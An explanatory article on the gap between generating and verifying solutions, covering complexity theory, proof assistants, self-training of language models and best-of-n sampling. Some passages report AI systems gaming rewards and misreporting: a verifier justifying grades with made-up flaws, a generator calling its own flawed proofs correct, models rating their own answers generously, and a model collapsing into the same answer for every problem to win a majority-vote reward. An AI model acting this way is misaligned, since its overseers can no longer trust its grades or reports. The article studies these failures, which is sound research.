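# The generation-verification gap, from complexity theory to language models

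## Why checking a solution can be easier than finding one

People and programs can often recognise a good solution faster than they can produce one. Checking a finished sudoku takes a minute, while filling it in may take an hour. AI researchers call a measured version of this asymmetry the generation-verification gap. In their setup, a generator is a model that proposes solutions, and a verifier is a program, trained model or person that judges them. The gap is the gain in average quality when the verifier's judgments are used to filter or reweight the generator's output. Developers of language models rely on that gain when they train a model on its own graded answers, and when they sample many answers to one question and return the best-rated one. The intuition behind both practices has an exact counterpart in computational complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how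 much time and memory problems require, but that counterpart is much narrower than the intuition.

### P, NP and certificates

Complexity theory sorts yes-or-no problems by how the number of steps needed to solve them grows with the length of the input. An algorithm counts as fast if its number of steps stays below some polynomial in the input length, such as $n^2$ or $n^3$, rather than growing exponentially, like $2^n$. The class P contains the problems that a fast algorithm can solve.

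The definition of the class NP rests on checking. A problem belongs to NP if there is a polynomial-time program $V(x, c)$, the verifier, and a polynomial $q$ such that for every input $x$

$$\text{the answer for } x \text{ is yes} \iff \text{some } c \text{ with } |c| \le q(|x|) \text{ makes } V(x,c) \text{ accept.}$$

The string $c$ is a certificate, which is extra information that comes with the problem and lets the verifier $V$ check a "yes" quickly. At least one short certificate passes if the true answer is yes, and no certificate does if the true answer is no. Every problem in P is also in NP, because $V$ can ignore the certificate and solve the problem itself.

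The standard example is 3-SAT. Its input is a list of clauses such as $x_1 \lor \lnot x_2 \lor x_3$, each of which joins up to three literals with "or". A literal is a true-or-false variable or its negation. The question is whether some assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies every clause. For a formula with 60 variables and 250 clauses, the certificate is a 60-bit assignment, and a program can check it by looking up at most $3 \times 250 = 750$ literals. Without a certificate, a program that tries every assignment has $2^{60}$ to test, or about $10^{18}$. At a billion assignments a second, that takes about 36 years, and adding one variable doubles the time.

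Brute force overstates the difficulty of finding a solution. As of 2026, the best proven running time for a randomised 3-SAT algorithm was about $1.307^n$ steps. For 60 variables that is only around ten million, and practical solvers handle such a formula almost instantly. But the growth is still exponential. A formula with 600 variables and 2,500 clauses would take roughly $10^{70}$ steps to solve at that rate, while checking a proposed solution would take 7,500 lookups.

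3-SAT is important because it is NP-complete, which means that any problem in NP can be translated into a 3-SAT formula in polynomial time. Stephen Cook proved the underlying theorem in 1971, and Leonid Levin proved it independently. A polynomial-time algorithm for 3-SAT would therefore solve every problem in NP in polynomial time, making P equal to NP.

### What the theory leaves open

Nobody has proved that P and NP differ, so it is still a conjecture that finding a solution can be harder, in this sense, than checking one. Most specialists believe it, and in a 2018 poll 88% of 124 respondents thought P and NP differ. In November 2026, after a run of AI-found proofs, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow still listed the question among the open problems and expected it to need techniques that AI would not come up with on its own (*Another Step Towards Optiland*, Fortnow 2026).

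A proof that P ≠ NP would concern only the worst cases as inputs grow without limit, so almost every formula that engineers care about could still be easy to solve. The verifier $V(x,c)$ would also still need someone to supply the certificate $c$. If someone claims that the 60-variable formula is satisfiable without giving a certificate, checking the claim means solving the formula.

The definition is also lopsided because it covers only "yes" answers. Suppose the 60-variable formula has no satisfying assignment. One failed assignment doesn't prove this, and a list of all $2^{60}$ failures would be far too long to check. Some unsatisfiable formulas have short refutations (a formula that demands both $x_1$ and $\lnot x_1$, say), but nobody knows a kind of short certificate that works for all of them. The class co-NP contains the problems whose "no" answers have short certificates. Unsatisfiability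 is in co-NP, since a satisfying assignment proves that the answer is "no", and most researchers think it is not in NP. Some problems are in both classes. For example, to show that a number has no factor between 1 and some bound, one can list its prime factors, and a program can quickly confirm that they are prime and multiply to the right number.

### How the known gap narrowed in October 2026

Even if 3-SAT has no polynomial-time algorithm, solving it might take only slightly more than polynomial time, so researchers wanted a hypothesis about how wide the gap is between finding a solution and checking one. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH): there is a constant $c > 0$ such that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time $2^{cn}$ on formulas with $n$ variables. If ETH is true, better algorithms can lower the base of the exponential, as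 the $1.307^n$ algorithms did, but not below $2^c$.

The hypothesis is false. Fortnow (2026), in *The Exponential Time Refutation*, gives the new bound from OpenAI's paper. The algorithm takes formulas with $n$ variables, $m$ clauses and any fixed number $k$ of literals per clause. It counts the satisfying assignments, which also settles whether there are any. Its running time is a polynomial in $n+m$ multiplied by $2^{g(n)}$, where

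$$g(n) = O\left(n \cdot \frac{\log\log n}{\sqrt{\log n}}\right).$$

The exponent is $n$ divided by a quantity that grows very slowly but without limit, so it eventually drops below $cn$ for any positive constant $c$. OpenAI's machine-checked proof covers a slightly weaker bound that is still enough to refute ETH. According to the provenance note on Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model found its own refutation on October 16 with no human input, using 14 million output tokens. Simpler proofs followed within days, and *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) pointed to another a month later.

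*Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* (Dias and Lima, 2026) uses a three-variable example to show how one version of the algorithm avoids trying every assignment. The formula $(x_1 \lor x_2) \land (x_2 \lor x_3)$ is satisfied by five of the eight assignments. Because the clauses share $x_2$, one cannot count solutions for each clause separately and multiply. The example replaces $x_2$ in the second clause with the blend $(1-T)x_2 + T x_3$, where $T$ is an adjustable number. Each clause is scored by a polynomial that equals 1 when the clause holds and 0 when it fails. Multiplying the scores and adding up over all assignments gives $5 - 2T$. At $T = 1$ the second clause mentions only $x_3$, so the formula splits into independent parts with three solutions and one solution, and the total is $3 \times 1 = 3$. The line has slope $-2$ there, so extending it back to $T = 0$ gives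 5, the count for the original formula.

For large formulas, the line becomes a high-degree polynomial. The algorithm computes its value and rates of change at several values of $T$ where the formula nearly splits, then uses them to reconstruct the polynomial's value at $T = 0$. Computing the rates of change takes the most work.

This is a large change in theory but makes no difference in practice. Szeider (2026), in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, used the paper's parameter choices to compute when the algorithm stops being an exhaustive search. The version that attains the main bound is an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, a number with more than 39,000 decimal digits. Dias and Lima found that, for formulas with a bounded number of clauses per variable, the proof guarantees a running time below $2^n$ only when the count of variables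 and clauses is more than a billion binary digits long. Fortnow predicts that no version of the algorithm will ever beat the solvers that engineers already use.

The result also does not extend to all of NP. In Subset Sum, the question is whether some of $n$ given numbers add up to a target, and in Travelling Salesman, it is whether a route through $n$ cities stays under a given length. Fortnow notes that the best algorithms still take about $2^{n/2}$ and $2^n$ steps, respectively, because translating either problem into 3-SAT increases the number of variables too much. The result does have a general consequence, which Fortnow credits to Bernardo Subercaseaux. If a multitape Turing machine, a standard mathematical model of a computer, can check certificates for a problem in $T$ steps, then a machine without a certificate can answer the problem in $2^{O(T(\log\log T)^3/\sqrt{\log T})}$ steps,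 compared with $2^{O(T)}$ for trying every certificate. This does not give a faster algorithm for Travelling Salesman, because $T$ counts every step of the check, including reading about $n^2$ entries in the table of distances.

The new exponent is still $n^{1-o(1)}$, which grows faster than $n$ to any fixed power below 1, such as $n^{0.99}$. In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) therefore propose falling back on a conjecture from 1990, the Satisfiability Hypothesis. They prove it equivalent to the claim that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in time $2^{n^{1-\varepsilon}}$ for any constant $\varepsilon > 0$, and they show that many lower bounds that relied on ETH still hold with a slightly smaller exponent. If the hypothesis holds, finding a solution takes nearly exponential time, while checking one takes time proportional to the length of the formula. Like ETH,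 which stood for 27 years, the hypothesis is unproven and could turn out to be false.

### Proofs as certificates

A mathematical proof is also a certificate. If the question is whether a statement has a formal proof of at most $N$ lines, the string $c$ is the proof itself, and the time allowed for checking it grows with $N$. Fortnow points out that if P equalled NP, one could efficiently find a proof of any theorem whose formal proof is not too long.

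A proof assistant is software that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language. Lean, the one that both ETH refutations used, reduces a finished proof to a single object, the proof term, which records every step in full. A small program called the kernel then tests each step against a fixed set of logical rules. *Lean*, a set of slides by the software's creator, Leonardo de Moura, gives a small example. A number $n$ is odd if some $k$ satisfies $n = 2k+1$, so to prove that 3 is odd, one supplies a value of $k$, called a witness. Given $k = 1$, the kernel computes $2 \times 1 + 1 = 3$ and accepts the proof, but given $k = 2$, it gets 5 and rejects it.

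Nobody has to trust whatever produced the proof term. It may have come from a mathematician, buggy automation or a language model, and an invalid step fails the check in every case. The verifier is independent of the proof generator, a design rule that LambdaClass' *The hitchhiker's guide to reading Lean 4 theorems* calls the de Bruijn criterion. An error in the kernel would be serious, which is one reason to keep it small and to have more than one. Slides that Lean (2026) published in June list a reference kernel in C++ and independent ones in Rust and in Lean's own language. Lean can also check proofs about programs. The slides describe a general-purpose AI that converted zlib, a widely used compression library, into Lean and proved that decompressing a compressed file returns the original data.

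For decades the obstacle was the time it took to write proofs in this form. *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026) gives a rule of thumb of forty hours for each page of an undergraduate textbook. If a page of research takes twenty times as long, OpenAI's 166-page paper on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, would have taken people 132,800 hours to formalize. OpenAI did it in 17 hours. The factor of twenty is a guess, but even if it were a thousand times too high, OpenAI would still have been faster. People must still confirm that the formal statement expresses the claim they meant.

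Some certificates are short enough to check by hand, and 2026 supplied a famous one. The Jacobian conjecture, which goes back to the nineteenth century, concerns maps that take $n$ complex numbers to $n$ complex numbers by polynomial formulas. The Jacobian determinant of such a map is an expression built from its derivatives, and where it is non-zero, the map can be undone locally. According to the conjecture, a map whose determinant is the same non-zero constant everywhere can be undone globally, by another polynomial map. In July 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample in three dimensions, found with the AI model Claude Fable:

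$$F(x,y,z) = \begin{pmatrix} (1+xy)^3 z + y^2(1+xy)(4+3xy) \\ y + 3x(1+xy)^2 z + 3xy^2(4+3xy) \\ 2x - 3x^2y - x^3 z \end{pmatrix}$$

To verify it, one computes the determinant, which is $-2$ everywhere, and then checks that $F$ sends the points $(0, 0, -\tfrac14)$, $(1, -\tfrac32, \tfrac{13}{2})$ and $(-1, \tfrac32, \tfrac{13}{2})$ to the same point, $(-\tfrac14, 0, 0)$. Because $F$ sends different points to the same point, it has no inverse. The third coordinate of $F(1, -\tfrac32, \tfrac{13}{2})$, for example, is $2 + \tfrac92 - \tfrac{13}{2} = 0$, and the rest is similar arithmetic.

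Finding the map was harder. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) counts the conditions it had to satisfy. The formulas have degree seven, so the determinant could have had degree 18, and all 1,329 of its non-constant coefficients must vanish (the post's figure of 1,299 is an arithmetic slip). A general polynomial of degree seven in three variables has only 120 coefficients to adjust. Tao called the check "an extremely quick verification" and thought it highly unlikely that brute force would have found the map. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) confirmed the arithmetic in Isabelle, a proof assistant comparable to Lean. Their entry, *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, is dated the day of the announcement.

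The counterexample was quick to check partly because a single exception disproves a claim about all maps. If the conjecture had been true, checking a few points could not have proved it, and mathematicians would have needed a general proof of unknown length. The two-dimensional case is still open.

### From complexity theory to AI training

*Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (Wei, 2025), a widely read post by the AI researcher Jason Wei, applies the idea to machine learning. It compares the effort of solving a task with the effort of checking a solution, without reference to polynomials or certificates. Sudoku is much easier to check than to solve. Wei says the same of the code behind a site like Instagram, which takes a team of engineers years to write, while any visitor can see whether the site works. That depends on what "works" covers, since a visitor would not notice a security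 hole. For other tasks, the two efforts are about equal. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers more or less means adding them again, and following someone else's data-processing script can take as long as writing one. Sometimes checking takes more effort. An essay full of false statements is quicker to write than to fact-check. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a second, but a trial of whether it benefits the general population would take years.

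Probably the most useful point in the post is that work done in advance can make a task easier to check. With an answer key, grading a competition mathematics problem takes one comparison. Reading code for errors is tedious, but with a test suite that covers enough cases, a computer can grade any number of submitted programs. Sometimes the preparation helps only partly. If the task is to name a Dutch footballer, a list of famous ones is enough to confirm many answers, but obscure players still have to be looked up.

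From this Wei derives the "verifier's law", according to which the ease of training an AI system on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. The reasoning goes through reinforcement learning, a method that has a model attempt a task many times and strengthens whatever earned a high score. Whoever can score attempts automatically can set up such training. Verifiability here has five components:

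- there is an objective truth, so that everyone agrees which solutions are good;
- checking one solution takes seconds;
- many solutions can go through the check at the same time;
- the score has little noise, meaning that it tracks real quality closely;
- the score is continuous, so that it ranks solutions instead of only passing or failing them.

Wei's main example is AlphaEvolve, a Google system that proposes candidate solutions, scores them and builds on the best. One of its problems was to find the smallest hexagon that holds eleven hexagons of side one. This problem has all five properties. It also avoids a common concern in machine learning, that a system will fit its training examples but fail on new ones, because the only goal is a good packing for this one problem.

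The evidence in the post is weaker than the word "law" implies. Wei's main support is that most AI benchmarks have been easy to verify and that AI systems have gone on to solve them. But Wei also remarks that a benchmark lacking the first four properties would struggle to become popular. The record therefore consists mostly of verifiable tasks, and it cannot show how much slower progress is on others. The mechanism is still plausible, because more graded attempts per hour give a model more to learn from. The accompanying prediction, that AI will solve every solvable problem with all five properties within a few years, can at least be tested.

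Language models lack several of the things that make the asymmetry exact in complexity theory, the most basic being the certificate. A model that answers a question with only "42" has provided nothing like a satisfying assignment, so without an answer key the judge has to solve the problem again. A written-out solution is closer to a certificate, but no proof-checking kernel can test ordinary prose line by line.

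A trained model that grades answers also makes errors, whereas the verifier $V$ in the definition of NP never accepts anything when the true answer is no. The model's false positive rate is the share of wrong answers that it accepts. When correct answers are rare, even a low false positive rate can mean that most accepted answers are wrong. Suppose a generator is right once in a hundred attempts, and a verifier accepts every right answer and 5% of the wrong ones. Only about one in six accepted answers is then correct.

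Finally, AI researchers measure average performance on a benchmark's questions, while complexity theory deals with the hardest inputs of each length. A model can show a large gap on arithmetic, which is in P, because it often makes mistakes that a calculator can detect. The same model can show no gap on an NP-complete puzzle if it cannot reliably check a solution. The size of the gap therefore depends on the generator, the verifier and the set of questions, so researchers have to measure it.

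## Self-improvement: training a model on answers it has graded itself

A language model can learn from its own answers if it judges them better than it produces them. The usual procedure starts with questions that have no answer key and repeats four steps:

1. The model samples many answers to each question.
2. The same model scores every answer.
3. A program drops the low scorers or gives the high scorers more weight.
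4. The developer trains the model on the result, and the updated model begins the next round.

The loop uses no outside data except the questions. It can still help when the model already solves a problem in some of its attempts. If the model tends to score its successful attempts higher, training on the high-scoring ones makes success more frequent.

### Defining the gap

The standard formal description comes from Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*. Let $f$ be the generator and $g$ the verifier. A utility $u(x,y)$ gives the true quality of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, for example 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and $J(f)$ is the average utility of the generator's answers. The verifier has no access to $u$, so it assigns its own score $\hat u_g(x,y)$. A function $w$ turns that score into a weight, which gives a reweighted generator:

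$$f[w(\hat u_g)](y \mid x) \propto f(y \mid x)\cdot w(\hat u_g(x,y)).$$

The simplest choice of $w$ is 1 above some threshold and 0 below it, which means keeping the answers that pass and discarding the rest. In this notation, the generation-verification gap is

$$\mathrm{gap}(f,g) = J(f[w(\hat u_g)]) - J(f).$$

In self-improvement, $g$ and $f$ are the same model. A generator that is already 99% accurate cannot have a gap above 1 percentage point, however good its verifier, so Song and colleagues also define a relative gap. They divide the gain on each prompt by the most the generator could have gained on it, then average over prompts.

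The loop works only if three conditions hold. First, the answers must vary in quality, because the verifier can't select better answers if the model always gives the same one. Second, the scores must be informative enough to produce a positive gap. Third, the update must be faithful, meaning that the trained model reproduces the reweighted answers. If the average quality of the trained model's answers is within $\varepsilon$ of that of the reweighted answers, the trained model improves on the old one by at least $\mathrm{gap}(f,g) - \varepsilon$.

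Suppose a model answers one question correctly in 40% of its samples. As a verifier, it accepts 80% of the correct answers and 30% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 samples, 32 correct and 18 wrong answers pass, so 64% of the accepted answers are correct. The gap is 24 points, and the relative gap is $24/60 = 0.40$. If training reproduces this mixture and the acceptance rates stay the same, a second round gives

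$$\frac{0.64 \times 0.8}{0.64 \times 0.8 + 0.36 \times 0.3} \approx 83\%.$$

Each round multiplies the odds of a correct answer by $0.8/0.3$, or about 2.7, so a third round would raise accuracy to 93%, and further rounds would bring it closer to 100%.

Real loops stall because the acceptance rates change from round to round. Suppose the verifier always accepts the same 18 wrong answers and rejects the same 8 correct ones. After one round, the model produces only answers the verifier accepts, including the wrong ones. The second round removes nothing, so the gap is zero and accuracy stays at 64%.

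Actual verifiers fall somewhere between these extremes. Repeating a judgment helps with their random mistakes, but not with mistakes they make every time. In *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026), a model judges each answer to a logic puzzle several times, and the answer passes only if enough of the judgments are favourable. Raising that threshold made verification more accurate.

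### Measurements on base models

Song and colleagues measured the gap in base models from 2023 and 2024, which had learned to predict text but had not yet had the further training that turns a model into an assistant. The models came from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families and had between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters. Each one produced 128 answers per prompt and judged every answer once. The study compared several ways of scoring:

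- in multiple-choice scoring, the score is the probability that the model gives to "Correct" rather than "Incorrect";
- in chain-of-thought scoring, the model writes a short justification and then a yes-or-no verdict or a score from 1 to 10;
- in a tournament, the model compares answers in pairs and eliminates the losers.

The table shows results for the Qwen-1.5 models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, when only answers that scored at least 8 out of 10 passed.

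| Parameters | Accuracy before filtering | Gap (points) | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 11.3% | −0.01 | −0.001 |
| 1.8 billion | 32.8% | 0.95 | 0.031 |
| 4 billion | 50.2% | 2.14 | 0.069 |
| 7 billion | 53.2% | 1.84 | 0.055 |
| 14 billion | 63.9% | 1.69 | 0.080 |
| 32 billion | 70.3% | 1.84 | 0.084 |
| 72 billion | 74.6% | 2.47 | 0.150 |

The gap itself is about 2 points for models with 4 billion or more parameters, with no clear trend. The relative gap rises with size, apart from a dip at 7 billion. Song and colleagues conjecture that, under a suitable scoring method, the relative gap grows linearly with the logarithm of the computation used in pre-training. The scoring method matters a lot. Multiple-choice scoring lowered the accuracy of the 14-billion model by as much as 5.6 points. The assistant versions of the Qwen models showed no clean trend.

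Song and colleagues also conclude that the smallest models cannot improve themselves, which is too strong a claim. It holds for the smallest Qwen-1.5 model, whose best gap under any method was 0.44 points. But Qwen-2 with 0.5 billion parameters gained up to 4.6 points from multiple-choice scoring, although it gained less than 1 point when it had to write a justification.

When one model graded another, a stronger verifier widened the gap and a stronger generator narrowed it, presumably because a stronger generator's remaining errors are harder to spot. Models also scored their own answers generously, most often giving them 10 out of 10. Combining verification methods widened the gap slightly. For Qwen-2 with 72 billion parameters, three methods used separately gave gaps of 2.1 to 2.5 points, while keeping only the answers that passed all three gave a gap of 3.7.

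The gains did not last when Song and colleagues repeated the loop. On GSM8K the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate for models of 7 to 72 billion parameters. The answers also became less diverse. Coverage, the chance that at least one of $n$ sampled answers is correct, rose for small $n$ but fell for large $n$. The 7-billion-parameter model became more reliable on questions it often solved, but lost some of the correct answers it had occasionally produced for other questions.

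In a further experiment, coverage did not fall when reference answers replaced the model's own judgments, but it still fell when the 72-billion-parameter model did the judging. This suggests that the loss of diversity here comes from wrong answers that the verifier accepts, as even a much stronger verifier sometimes does, and not from training on the model's own output.

The gain in accuracy after training can overstate the gap. The 7- and 14-billion-parameter models gained more in the first round than filtering could account for, because training also taught them to put answers in the required format.

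On Natural Questions, a set of trivia questions, every model's gap was below 1 point, although the largest Qwen-2 model answered 41% correctly. Song and colleagues suspect that a model that never learned a fact can neither produce it nor recognise it. *The Future of Facts* (2026) discusses this question.

The other task was sudoku on a 4×4 grid. Checking a finished grid only requires looking at four rows, four columns and four blocks, and comparing the grid with the given digits. Yet only three base models gained more than 1 percentage point, all of them among the largest. Qwen-2 with 72 billion parameters went from 8.8% to 25.8%, and Llama-3.1 with 70 billion went from 1.7% to 7.2%, but the equally large Llama-2 and Llama-3 models gained nothing. These results show that a check that is easy in the formal sense need not be easy for a language model. Song and colleagues guess, after the fact,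 that models see plenty of checked mathematics in pre-training but little checked sudoku.

### Sharpening

The data-processing inequality, a standard theorem of information theory, implies that a model's own outputs cannot supply information the model lacked. The improvement must come from something the model already contains but that rarely appears in its outputs. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, call the process "sharpening", meaning that training shifts the model towards the answers it already scores highest.

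Their main example uses the simplest possible score, the probability the model assigns to a complete answer. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so the probability of a finished answer is easy to compute by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. Finding the most probable answer is NP-hard in the worst case, so the asymmetry from complexity theory does apply to language models here.

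A model that picks the most likely token at every step can miss the most likely answer. Suppose the first token is A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4. A leads to six different answers, each with an overall probability of 0.1, while B leads to one answer with probability 0.4. Token-by-token choice starts with A and ends at an answer a quarter as likely as B's. If the model instead samples several answers and trains on the most likely one, B's answer becomes more common. Huang and colleagues prove that token-by-token choice always finds B's answer once its probability is above one half.

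The cost depends on how rare the best-scoring answer $y^*(x)$ is to begin with. Huang and colleagues measure this by

$$C = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{1}{\pi(y^*(x)\mid x)}\right],$$

where $\pi$ is the original model. If the best-scoring answer has a probability of one in a thousand, it takes about a thousand samples to see it once. They prove that, in the worst case, any method that only samples answers and looks up their probabilities needs a number of samples that grows almost in proportion to $C$. Deliberate exploration can get around the limit, but only for models with additional structure.

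Sharpening improves accuracy only if likely answers also tend to be correct. Huang and colleagues sampled 50 answers per question, trained the model on the likeliest, and compared the result with the original model's token-by-token choice. The accuracy of Phi-3.5-Mini, a small Microsoft model, rose by 19% on the harder mathematics problems of the MATH benchmark, 12% on logic questions and 2% on GSM8K. These are relative increases at the best point of training, for combinations of model and task that had looked promising beforehand. In a test without training, choosing the likeliest answer from more samples lowered one OpenAI model's accuracy on GSM8K, because short answers, which leave out the reasoning, have high probabilities.

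### A model of the slowdown

Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, describe how the loop runs down. They track two kinds of uncertainty, both measured as an average negative log-probability. $U_s$ is the uncertainty of an ordinary sampled answer and $U_v$ that of an answer selected with the model's own scores. The difference $G = U_s - U_v$ drives both down:

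$$\frac{dU_s}{dt} = -\alpha(kG-b), \qquad \frac{dU_v}{dt} = -\beta(kG-b), \qquad \alpha > \beta.$$

Subtracting one equation from the other and solving gives

$$G(t) = \frac{b}{k} + \left(G_0 - \frac{b}{k}\right)e^{-k(\alpha-\beta)t}.$$

The gap therefore shrinks exponentially to $b/k$, which need not be zero, and the model stops improving. For a given initial $U_v$, a larger initial gap $G_0$ leads to a lower final uncertainty.

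Over ten rounds of training, Phi-4-mini's accuracy on the MATH training problems rose from 30% to 45%, and exponential curves fitted its uncertainties well. This is fairly weak support for the equations, because almost any curve that levels off would fit ten points about as well. The equations also describe certainty rather than correctness, and a model can become certain of wrong answers. When Sun and colleagues added a limited number of answers from a stronger model, DeepSeek-V3, the timing made little difference. On MATH, Phi-4-mini reached the same final accuracy, to within 0.8 points, whether the added answers came early, late or evenly throughout.

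### Training on the majority vote

A model can also grade its answers by majority vote instead of judging each one. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) had Qwen2.5-Math-7B write 32 solutions to each problem and treated the most common final answer as correct. They then used reinforcement learning to reward every solution that reached that answer.

At first this worked about as well as training with an answer key. On two of three training sets, it roughly doubled the base model's score on competition problems outside the training data, matching the peak accuracy of training with the answer key. On the third, a harder set of about 17,000 problems called DAPO, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps, at 75% of what training with the answer key eventually achieved, then collapsed just as the reward jumped. The model had begun to write nearly random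 text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem.

The reward makes this outcome unsurprising, because a model that always gives the same answer always agrees with itself. Three remedies helped:

- stopping early, with 1% of the problems and their answers set aside to find the peak;
- taking the majority answers from the original model once, instead of from the changing model at every step;
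- training on only the easiest third of the problems, which delayed the collapse.

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) also reports that training on self-derived rewards succeeds at first and then collapses, and finds that small datasets prevent the collapse.

Training on majority votes succeeds at first even though the majority is often wrong. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) attributes this to the model learning from many problems at once. A problem's own label accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem, and the other problems in the batch account for the rest. If the wrong labels push the model in unrelated directions, their effects largely cancel. In five models, the average update from majority votes pointed in the same direction as the update from correct answers, within measurement error.

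Random errors shrink the expected update without changing its direction. If each reward is flipped independently with probability $\varepsilon < 1/2$, the expected update is $(1-2\varepsilon)$ times the correct one, so flipping 30% of rewards shrinks it to 40% of its correct size. When Wilson and colleagues instead flipped 30% by a rule, penalising the longest correct solutions and rewarding the shortest wrong ones, the update no longer pointed in the correct direction. Whether a verifier's errors follow a pattern therefore matters more than how often it errs.

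This also fits the collapse, since giving the same answer to every problem is an extreme case of a shared error. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) traces collapse to coupling between problems, through which a preference for an answer on some problems spreads to others. Correcting the overall imbalance between answers did not prevent collapse, because the instability moved elsewhere. Wilson and colleagues found that even without a collapse, training on correct answers gave better final results than training on self-graded answers.

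### Training the verifier

If the loop stalls on errors the verifier cannot detect, a better verifier should keep it going, but ordinary training does not reliably produce one. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained two versions of each of three Qwen2.5 models. They rewarded one version for solving mathematics problems and the other only for correctly judging whether its own solutions were right. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks, average solution length, and accuracy in judging another model's solutions.

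| Model and training | Accuracy in solving | Tokens per solution | Accuracy in judging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion, solving | 20.2% | 1,604 | 46.0% |
| 1.5 billion, judging | 21.7% | 1,227 | 62.3% |
| 3 billion, solving | 28.5% | 3,273 | 55.2% |
| 3 billion, judging | 29.5% | 1,936 | 65.7% |
| 7 billion, solving | 38.9% | 4,458 | 68.8% |
| 7 billion, judging | 38.4% | 1,152 | 69.5% |

Training the models to solve problems barely changed the smallest model's ability to judge answers and made the 3-billion-parameter model worse at it. Models trained to judge answers could solve problems about as well as models trained directly to solve them, and their solutions were shorter. Alternating between the two kinds of training did slightly better than training only on solving problems, with the largest model scoring 40.3% rather than 38.9%.

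The asymmetry is weakest in that model, where training on solutions improved judgment by 4.4 points and training on judgment improved it by 5.0. Chen and colleagues did not test larger models or subjects other than mathematics. Their method also needs reference answers to determine whether the model's judgments are right, so it does not let a model improve without outside data.

Grading against reference answers lets lucky guesses pass. *Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers* (2026) adds a program that checks the arithmetic in each written solution. The program accepted about 52% of the solutions in the first round, compared with about 80% for majority voting. However, many mathematical arguments contain little arithmetic to check, and a proof may have no final answer.

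Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, worked on such proofs, written in ordinary language. They first trained a verifier to predict expert grades of 0, 0.5 or 1. The verifier could get full reward by predicting the right grade but justifying it with made-up flaws, so they trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to check whether the reported flaws were real. With its feedback, the average quality of the verifier's analyses, as rated by the meta-verifier, rose from 0.85 to 0.96.

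Shao and colleagues then used the verifier's grades as rewards to train a proof generator. When the generator had to write and assess a proof in a single response, it tended to label the proof correct even where the separate verifier easily found mistakes. They therefore based 76% of the reward on the proof and 24% on how accurately the generator assessed it.

As the generator improves, its mistakes become subtler and the gap closes. To keep it open, Shao and colleagues spent more computation on verification. The verifier analyses each new proof many times, and the meta-verifier checks the flaws it reports. If the meta-verifier confirms enough of the analyses that gave the lowest grade, the proof receives that grade. If it confirms none of the reported flaws, the proof receives full marks. Unclear cases go to experts or are discarded. The grades then train the next verifier. If a single analysis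 had a 20% chance of finding a certain flaw, at least one of 16 independent analyses would find it with a probability of $1 - 0.8^{16} \approx 97\%$, but repetition would not help with a flaw that the verifier can never detect.

In the last two rounds, these automatic grades entirely replaced human ones, and spot checks showed that they agreed well with experts. Shao and colleagues did not run a comparison in which the verifier stayed fixed. At its highest compute setting, the finished system kept refining its proofs until one passed all 64 of its own checks or it ran out of attempts. Experts judged that it solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. On the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition, it scored 118 out of 120, where the best human score was 90. When it failed to solve a problem completely, it could usually identify what was wrong with its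 proof.

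## Best-of-n sampling: choosing among many answers

A verifier can also improve answers without changing the model. In best-of-n sampling, a program draws $n$ answers to a question from the generator and returns the one the verifier rates highest. The method avoids the stalling seen in self-training because it has no training rounds, but it requires generating and checking $n$ answers for every new question.

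Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) used an early version of best-of-n sampling for language models in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, the OpenAI paper that introduced GSM8K. They trained a verifier to judge whether a solution was correct, generated many solutions to each problem and kept the one the verifier ranked highest. As the training data grew, this method improved faster than fine-tuning the generator did.

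Best-of-$n$ sampling answers a question correctly only if at least one of the $n$ answers is correct and the verifier picks a correct one. Accuracy therefore cannot exceed coverage, the fraction of questions with at least one correct answer among the $n$, however good the verifier is.

### Coverage

If each answer is correct with probability $p$, independently of the others, all $n$ are wrong with probability $(1-p)^n$, so

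$$\text{coverage} = 1-(1-p)^n.$$

At $p = 5\%$, coverage is 40% with ten answers and 99.4% with a hundred. With a perfect verifier, accuracy would equal coverage.

Measured coverage grows much more slowly, because $p$ differs from question to question. A model that always solves 5% of a benchmark and never solves the rest also has an average $p$ of 5%, but its coverage stays at 5% however many answers it writes. Across a benchmark, a wrong answer to a question makes it more likely that the next answer to that question is wrong.

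*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky et al., 2024) measured coverage with up to 10,000 answers per problem. On CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, the small model Gemma-2B solved 0.02% of problems with one attempt and 7.1% with 10,000. If every problem had been equally hard, the formula would have given 86%. Coverage still rose over the whole range, often staying close to the curve $\exp(a n^b)$, where $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants.

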